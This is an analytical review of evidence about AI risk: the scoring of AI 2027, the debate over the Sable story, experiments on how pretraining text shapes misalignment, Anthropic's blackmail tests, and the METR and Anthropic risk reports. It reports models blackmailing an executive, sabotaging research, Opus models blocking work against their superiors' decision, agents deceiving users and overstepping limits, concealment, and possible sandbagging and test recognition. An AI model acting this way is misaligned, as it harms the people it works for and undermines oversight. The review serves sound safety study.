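The overall figure depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged the results by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The result also depends on which version of the scenario the graders use. The project had published a graph predicting how long a coding task AI systems could complete 80% of the time, but it contained an error. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the original graph. A sceptic could fairly insist on using the graph, because that was the prediction readers saw.

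A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the scenario if people with other views expected something else. Forecasters in a separate survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, so the revenue prediction in *AI 2027* is a meaningful success. The same forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, so making the same mistake does little to distinguish *AI 2027* from other forecasts. Some of the qualitative predictions deserve almost no credit. For example, the project acknowledges that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario.

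Other predictions are hard to grade. The scenario predicted that no incidents in late 2025 would be as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as when a Google chatbot told a user to die. Then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and the project could not decide how far this exclusion applied.

#### The latest results

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Progress had not necessarily sped up, because they had dropped the old predictions about computing power in late 2025 and benchmarks in mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been disappointing. They thought the scenario's account of early 2026, which focused on automated coding, was very accurate. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China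 had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the largest numerical error concerned how important the public considered AI. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of this, which may be true but is easy to decide after a prediction fails.

In November, one measure moved sharply in the scenario's favour. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI perhaps responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if this is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting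 model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

The story therefore did better on this measure than the more elaborate model its authors built later. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the whole scenario was not regraded. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

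Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that outperform the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that moving forecasts earlier is justified but puts the chance of such systems arriving in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

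Another weakness of the multiplier is that graders can lower it if progress is slower than the scenario predicted, and keep the rest of the story. The method allows for events to go in a different direction entirely, but it does not specify how much divergence would count. The 70–90% figure helps readers judge the scenario's speed, but it is weaker evidence that the later events, such as a rapid transition to superintelligence, will follow.

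### The dispute over Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote one of the three parts of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes human control and causes human extinction. They do not present the plot as a prediction, because they think the ending is easy to predict but the path to it is not, much as a chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. By the standard Yudkowsky set in 2007, the story illustrates their argument but is not evidence that the ending will happen, so the argument has to be convincing without it.

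In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) contend that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails because it uses stories where it needs data. The chapter on why AI systems would acquire dangerous goals contains an 800-word dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but effectively no empirical research. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world.

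Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases in an online appendix, including the blackmail tests and Grok's antisemitism, and say that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model's friendliness is little evidence about its goals, because training would produce friendly output whatever those goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to a coworker who brings cookies to the office, who could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone. They argue that the theory is unfalsifiable if both friendly and hostile behaviour fit it.

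A commenter on the essay defends arguments that do not rest on observed cases. The commenter sees good reasons to think that the relevant behaviour will not appear, or will be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. In this view, if a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a future model could do so too. The commenter adds that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the tests as artificial, although the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was plausible.

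The commenter is right that an argument can be valid without an observed case, as Galileo's example shows. But Galileo derived a contradiction from his opponents' own belief, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to establish what current training methods will produce. At least one of their premises, that these methods give AI systems goals very different from ours, is a claim about the world, and even a coherent story can't support it.

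The appendix also commits them, perhaps unwillingly, to treating good test results as evidence against their theory. Anyone who cites failures like blackmail as support for it has to accept this. Suppose their theory gives a 90% chance that tests will turn up such failures, and a more optimistic theory gives 60% (invented figures). Finding such failures then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of their theory. Finding none would have had a ratio of 10% to 40%, or 0.25, and would have counted heavily against it.

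Barnett and colleagues make a similar mistake in the other direction. They write that the theory most naturally predicts AI systems plotting to kill everyone, yet people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. But the theory concerns systems powerful enough to succeed, so it does not clearly predict that weaker ones would try. They reasonably ask for predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, without demanding an existing superintelligence as proof. But a theory that makes few predictions about those earlier systems may still be true.

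The deeper disagreement is about whether developers will have time to learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers get only one try, because any solution must already work when an AI first becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which systems can resist control in some situations but not others, and developers can find and fix problems. Neither the Sable story nor the safety record of cars and planes cited by Barnett and colleagues can settle this. Evidence about how quickly capabilities grow, and whether fixes keep working as capabilities grow, would help more.

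### What makes a scenario possible to score

*AI 2027* can be scored in part because it gave figures and dates before the events. Sable's story makes no such commitments, so even if nothing like its plot ever happened, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they never predicted the path. Their prediction about the ending would remain untested until someone built a superintelligence.

Besides giving a date, a forecaster needs to name the measure and say what result would count as failure. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an outside reviewer, graded three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The reviewer stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it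 harder to reinterpret a prediction later. *AI 2027* would be easier to assess if it had stated in advance what evidence would count against its story as a whole.

Probabilities help as well, and this is where a forecast can do what Yudkowsky said a story cannot. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues also gave ranges for the arrival of a system so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each of the three named the dates by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening:

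| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If no such system exists by May 2030, that will count strongly against Kokotajlo's forecast but hardly at all against Lifland's. The forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them harder to score. Although the three forecasters share a model, their median dates span more than two years, which a reader could not learn from the story.

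Yudkowsky and Soares could make part of their case testable without predicting Sable's path. For example, they could name a kind of failure they expect to persist in more capable models despite specific changes in training, state how often it should occur, and say what result would lower their confidence. Barnett and colleagues could state how rare the same failure should become if repeated fixes work. If the two predictions differed, the results would favour one side, but they would not establish how a superintelligence would behave.

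## Fiction as a cause of model behaviour

Even a story that contains no useful information about real AI systems may affect how they behave, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about both. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If AI characters in that text usually resist being switched off, the model learns that resistance is a likely continuation. In the later stage, post-training, developers train the model on conversations and tasks so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. This training cannot cover every situation, and if a test reads like the opening of a thriller, the model may respond as an AI character in a thriller would.

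The claim that fiction affects model behaviour does not depend on whether stories are good evidence about AI. Someone can dismiss *The Terminator* as evidence and still worry about what models learn from descriptions of it. If a model did learn to resist shutdown from films, that would not show that the film-makers were good forecasters, since they would have been right only because somebody used their work as training data. To test the causal claim, researchers have to vary the text that a model learns from.

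### Training models on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each and varied the material about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up roughly 9% of the pretraining data. They trained further versions on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes decision. For some of these versions, the AI in the documents always chose the aligned action, meaning the one its developers would want, and for others it always chose the misaligned one.

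The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. One question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, was whether the model would make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to scenarios without matching documents.

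These are the shares of misaligned answers. The last column shows the first set of questions again after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
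| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding aligned examples cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% on the first set of questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions. The held-out result is more informative because each question in the first set had about 2,800 matching documents, and a model could have learned the answers from those. After post-training, the model with aligned examples still gave far fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one.

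The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is more mixed. The model trained with extra bad examples chose misaligned actions 51% of the time, which is no clear sign of a preference, since guessing would give 50%. On the held-out questions, the extra examples made no difference. The model did prefer misaligned answers when the researchers added the examples only at the end, but the web's stories about evil AI are spread throughout pretraining. When the extra examples were also spread throughout pretraining, the model gave fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

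The benefit of removing text about AI is also less certain than it looks. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour whichever answer came first. Because every question appeared in both orders, a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. This tendency may have pulled the ordinary model's score towards 50% and exaggerated the gap between it and the filtered model. It doesn't explain the effect of aligned examples, which lowered the score from 31% to 4% when added to the filtered text.

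All of these results come from small models choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting as an agent in an office. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect that Tice and colleagues measured persisted through more than two million conversations, perhaps because they used about a thousand times as much synthetic text.

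### Fiction and other writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* is good evidence that writing about AI can influence a model, but it hardly separates the effect of fiction from that of other writing. The filter removed news, research and science fiction about AI together. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues point out that the natural text about misbehaving AI also ranges from fiction to technical papers on deception and scheming. If such text does make models worse, both safety research and fiction have contributed.

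The researchers also tried stories alone. One set rewrote public-domain fiction to include a friendly AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal AI companion. Another contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented label in place of a name. Both sets were much less effective than the mixed documents.

This doesn't show that fiction has little influence. The stories were mostly about ordinary life, while the mixed documents described the kind of high-stakes decision that the test covered, so the two differed in subject as well as genre. Many of the words in a story also go to scenery and plot. A fairer comparison would present the same decisions once as stories and once as reports. These stories were also all about good AI, whereas the popular claim is that stories about evil AI do harm.

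### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional executive. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
2. Another part of post-training, such as training for ability, had produced it as a side effect.
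3. The safety training had a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now believe the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the blackmail test gave it control of an email account.

Part of the evidence comes from running a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. The rate should have risen if the safety training had caused the blackmail, so this result counts against the first explanation. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because the reduced version concentrated on safety and omitted much of the training that would be at fault.

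Another experiment changed the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on its general expectations of AI characters.

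Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They generated 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. A model trained on these stories misbehaved significantly less than one that was not, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a much larger collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, they added about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

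These results are better than those Tice and colleagues obtained with fiction, possibly because the models were more capable or because the stories narrated the character's reasons. They show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories work better than essays on the same themes. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what makes the stories effective.

### Did stories about evil AI cause it?

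Anthropic's public statement claimed more than these experiments showed. In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) paraphrased this as "fictional stories about artificial intelligence on the internet". Kutasov and colleagues also make the link with fiction, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but this is a conjecture that none of their experiments tests.

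A remedy can work without revealing the cause. Good stories might reduce blackmail even if Claude had learned it from thrillers and court reports about human blackmailers. To test whether fiction about evil AI was the cause, researchers would have to remove it from the pretraining text, leave everything else in place, retrain the model and rerun the test. They could then do the same with text about human blackmail. This would be expensive for a large model, since even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained each took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

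The experiments are therefore strong evidence that better training text reduces the behaviour, and moderate evidence that the behaviour existed before post-training. They do not show which text it came from.

Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* criticises Anthropic for blaming humanity's writing instead of taking responsibility. Anthropic does benefit from an explanation that places the origin of the problem outside the company, so independent tests of it are desirable. But the criticism is less fair to the full technical account, in which the main failure is a gap in Anthropic's own safety training.

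### "It was only acting out a story"

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) argues that the blackmail finding matters even if the behaviour came from fiction, because the executive receives the same threat whether it comes from a wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one. Some people dismiss the finding because they think the model recognised a familiar plot and continued it, which would reveal nothing about real danger.

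That reply is right about the harm, but it assumes that the model would also make the threat outside a test. Whether it would depends on what prompts the model to draw on the story. The prompt may be a conflict in which an agent faces replacement and holds damaging information, which could happen in a real office, though rarely. It may instead be the contrived neatness of the scenario, where every email in the inbox bears on the plot, which is unlikely in a real office. Researchers could test which it is by keeping the conflict but burying it in months of ordinary correspondence.

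The evidence so far gives the objection little support. Anthropic found that Claude blackmailed the executive less often in the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. We might expect the opposite if it had blackmailed him because it took the scenario for fiction, although the comparison cannot establish a cause. Lynch and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scenario where it could secretly sabotage an experiment. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. The model therefore did not need to voice suspicion to sabotage the experiment, though 20 runs are too few to detect a modest effect.

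Real deployments can also share features of the test. In the original blackmail test, the model was called Alex, and companies that build products on a model often give the assistant a name of their own. The experiment with names suggests that doing so can weaken Claude's safety training.

A model can do real damage even when the setting is imagined. In the security tests, which were artificial exercises, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer targeted a real person, even though it may have been following a pattern from human quarrels online.

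The objection is right that predicting a model's behaviour in new situations requires knowing why it misbehaved. A model that had only learned a plot should misbehave mainly in situations that resemble the plot, while a model with a stable aim of surviving should also resist a routine software update that involves no villain or secret. But even the first, less alarming explanation predicts misbehaviour wherever the plot recurs.

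### "Newer models score zero"

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. How much this shows depends on how the company achieved it. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

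| Added training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

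The second and third rows differ in how the researchers produced the answers. For the set that led to the 3% result, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and the rules, then removed this instruction before training on the answers. The model behaved well in both sets, so the improvement from 15% to 3% probably came from the reasoning shown in the answers.

The advice set is less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The set's quality mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the final step to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%.

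Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the three tests and training on 3 million tokens of advice worked equally well on those tests. In a broader automated assessment unlike the training scenarios, the model trained on the advice performed best, while training on the similar scenarios brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call training on scenarios like the tests risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

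Anthropic had used this kind of training on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of perfect scores, had also been trained on similar material.

An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that a model has broadly stopped harming people to reach its goals. If the claim is true, the model gets a perfect score with probability 0.95. If the claim is false but the model has practised on similar scenarios, that probability might still be 0.80. A perfect score then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and should raise the reader's belief only to 54%. If the model has not practised, the second probability might be 0.20,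 and the same score should raise the belief to 83%.

The perfect scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train those models on the test-like scenarios, but the scores are still weaker evidence than results from a fresh test. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models pretrained before the blackmail study was published, so the pretraining data could not have included text about it. Newer models may have been trained on such text. The researchers also used these tests to compare many sets of training data, so the tests influenced the choice of methods even when nothing in the training resembled them. A stronger check would use scenarios that outsiders wrote after training was complete.

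Lynch and colleagues also ran several of the newer Claude models through the scenario in which Gemini committed sabotage. In it, the model objects to an experiment on another AI, and its superiors decide to go ahead anyway. No Claude model secretly interfered, but Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5 of 20. Both told the team what they had done. This is much milder than blackmail, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke trouble. Still, both models sometimes overrode the people in charge, even though they belong to the generation with perfect scores on the blackmail test.

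## Combining the evidence in a risk assessment

Someone assessing the risk from an AI system usually has several kinds of evidence, such as a few incident reports, a developer's test results and many news stories. Before combining them, the assessor has to find out how many separate observations they contain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1/9, and then finds three reports that support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If three people made separate observations, the ratios multiply:

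1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or about 88%

If all three reports rest on one transcript, the second and third add nothing:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or about 31%

Many real cases fall between independent confirmation and simple repetition. A second reporter who asks the company for its logs might discover that the first story was wrong, so a confirmation adds some evidence. If the second and third reports each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the reader's belief would rise to 50%.

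Duplicates are easy to miss because they come from different organisations. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating the danger from its own models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The OECD's automated monitor created an entry dated the same day, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The article and the entry both came from Anthropic's report, and the higher rating came partly from incidents that were already public, so a reader who counts the incidents, the rating, the article and the entry separately counts the same events four times.

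Research can repeat evidence in the same way. METR listed 44 agent incidents, 21 of which it took from Anthropic's system cards. The Decoder later cited the list as a sign that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. Someone who cites the system cards, the list and the article has at most one set of observations for those 21 cases.

Separate events can also share a cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems all happened in tests that one partner had built, and the same kind of mistake had connected those tests to the internet. The four cases are therefore weaker evidence about other settings than four break-ins in unrelated settings would be.

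To check whether pieces of evidence depend on each other, an assessor can imagine that one transcript was fake, or one test setup faulty, and ask which other pieces would lose their value. Shared tools can also create dependence. If two teams use the same model to search their logs, both may miss the same thing.

### Three ways of combining unlike evidence

#### Bayesian updating

In principle, Bayes' theorem can combine any kind of evidence, because an assessor can express each piece as a likelihood ratio. It also accounts for dependence between reports if the assessor asks how probable each new report is given the earlier ones. But these probabilities are hard to find. For example, nobody has measured how often a company would publish an embarrassing system card if its models were safe.

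Small disagreements about these numbers can compound. Suppose two assessors both start at 1% and consider six independent pieces of evidence. One gives each piece a likelihood ratio of 2 and ends at 39%. The other gives each a ratio of 3 and ends at 88%. It would be hard to say which of them was wrong about any single piece. The method is most useful for finding which assumptions most affect the conclusion. A final figure on its own can make those assumptions look better founded than they are.

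#### Graded certainty

Medical guideline panels often avoid such figures by using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008. A panel rates its certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then moves the rating down or up for stated reasons. Nobody has set official GRADE rules for AI behaviour, but the reasons carry over fairly well:

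| Reason in GRADE | Effect on the rating | A counterpart in evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Testers rewrote a scenario until the model misbehaved |
| Inconsistency | Down | Two measures of evaluation awareness give opposite results |
| Indirectness | Down | A test at a fictional company stands in for work at a real one |
| Imprecision | Down | A rate rests on ten bad runs |
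| Publication bias | Down | Developers disclose some incidents and keep others private |
| Large effect | Up | A behaviour is almost absent until testers add one condition |
| Dose–response | Up | Harder tasks produce steadily more break-ins |
| Remaining biases would have weakened the result | Up | A developer with reasons to play down a behaviour still finds a lot of it |

The panel has to write down why it moved a rating, so that others can challenge a particular step. Mengesha and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent for the confidence labels in their method for tracking incidents. In that method, the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates limits confidence in the result.

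GRADE works less well for existence claims. It was built to judge the effects of treatments across many patients, so a single case report would start near the bottom of the scale, even if it were as conclusive as the report of the kidney stone made of the patient's own medicine. GRADE also gives no probability, and reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating by a level. A new AI model may also replace the one the evidence is about within months, and almost all the evidence is then indirect. A scale that rates nearly everything "low" or "very low" does little to separate better evidence from worse.

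#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long had to write them. The argument starts with a claim such as "deploying this agent does not pose an unacceptable risk" and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe several arguments a developer might make about AI. The simplest, inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Others rely on control measures or on the system's trustworthiness.

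One way to state confidence in a safety case is to assign a probability to each small claim and calculate the probability of the whole argument. If an argument needs five claims and each is 95% certain, the whole argument is 77% certain when the claims are independent. It could be as low as 75% if no two claims ever fail together, or as high as 95% if they always do. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a set of necessary claims more likely to hold as a whole, whereas shared sources weaken the support that several reports give to a single claim.

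Another approach is to list defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false, and investigate them one at a time. Confidence in the claim grows as each defeater is answered. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. Graydon and Holloway had earlier shown that proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results.

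The weakness of a safety case is that its authors usually know which conclusion they need. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A list of defeaters only partly fixes this, because the same people may miss the objection that matters.

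### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combines most of these kinds of evidence. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than a single product because a model can be dangerous inside a company long before its release.

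METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what agents can do, motive covers whether they might attempt something harmful, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could get past a company's safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It compared the results with companies' accounts of how they used agents and with public information about agents' performance on real work. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

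The 44 incidents were METR's main public evidence about motive. METR also considered what behaviour the companies' training rewarded, the companies' own red-teaming, and experiments with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It gave little weight to standard tests of propensity or to demonstrations in invented settings, and its incident list excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

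Of the 44 incidents, METR observed 18 in its own capability tests and found 24 in public documents, most of which it believes describe real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. The list therefore can't give a rate, and counting entries isn't a sound way to compare developers. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the public cases and OpenAI for three, but this may only mean that Anthropic describes more incidents in detail. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader scored the severity of each incident, including seven that METR took from the Opus 4.7 system card.

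METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected the second finding to weaken within months as capabilities grew.

The two halves of the conclusion rest on different evidence. The reassuring half is that agents lack the necessary ability because they perform poorly at stealth and strategy, and several kinds of test support this. The evidence about motive is less direct. Agents often deceived users or overstepped limits to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The word "plausibly" in the conclusion is fair because an agent could start a rogue deployment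 as a shortcut to finishing a task, but none of the listed incidents was itself a rogue deployment.

METR's list includes no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. This offers limited reassurance, because METR can only include incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent that succeeded would be less likely to be noticed. METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

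The terms of the exercise also limited the evidence that readers saw. A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved non-public information for publication, so readers cannot know whether one did. Companies could redact their own information, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, no company had the right to approve the final industry-wide report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

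### How Anthropic assesses its own models

Developers now write similar assessments of themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but higher than before. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely. By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low". These labels show that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but a reader cannot tell from them whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

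Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment covers eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It then separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from severe misalignment that it might have missed, and divides the latter into a pervasive kind, which would appear across many situations, and a kind that only particular contexts would trigger. For each, the estimate of risk is roughly

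chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that nothing stops it

Anthropic regards known misalignment as certain to exist but unlikely to do catastrophic harm. For unknown, pervasive misalignment, it relies on its judgment that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It thinks it only somewhat likely that the company would contain the harm if such misalignment did exist.

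Four arguments support "very unlikely". Earlier Claude models did not turn out to have this problem. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. The actual training seems unlikely to have produced the problem, and assessments of the finished models did not find it. These arguments are less independent than they look, because they depend heavily on another of Anthropic's claims, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". If a model could hide its behaviour from the company's checks, several of the arguments would fail together.

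An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a reader gives hidden misalignment a 20% chance before looking at four checks, all of which come back clean. A misaligned model that can't hide would pass each check one time in three, so it would pass all four only once in 81. If that were the whole story, the clean results would have a likelihood ratio of 81 against hidden misalignment, and the reader's belief in it would fall to 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four checks. It would then pass all of them with probability

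0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11

The ratio drops from 81 to 9, and belief falls only to about 2.7%. A hundred more checks of the same kind could not raise the ratio above 10. It would be more useful to find out whether the model can hide its behaviour from them.

The first limitation Anthropic lists in its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, it also concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than it thinks and could underperform on purpose.

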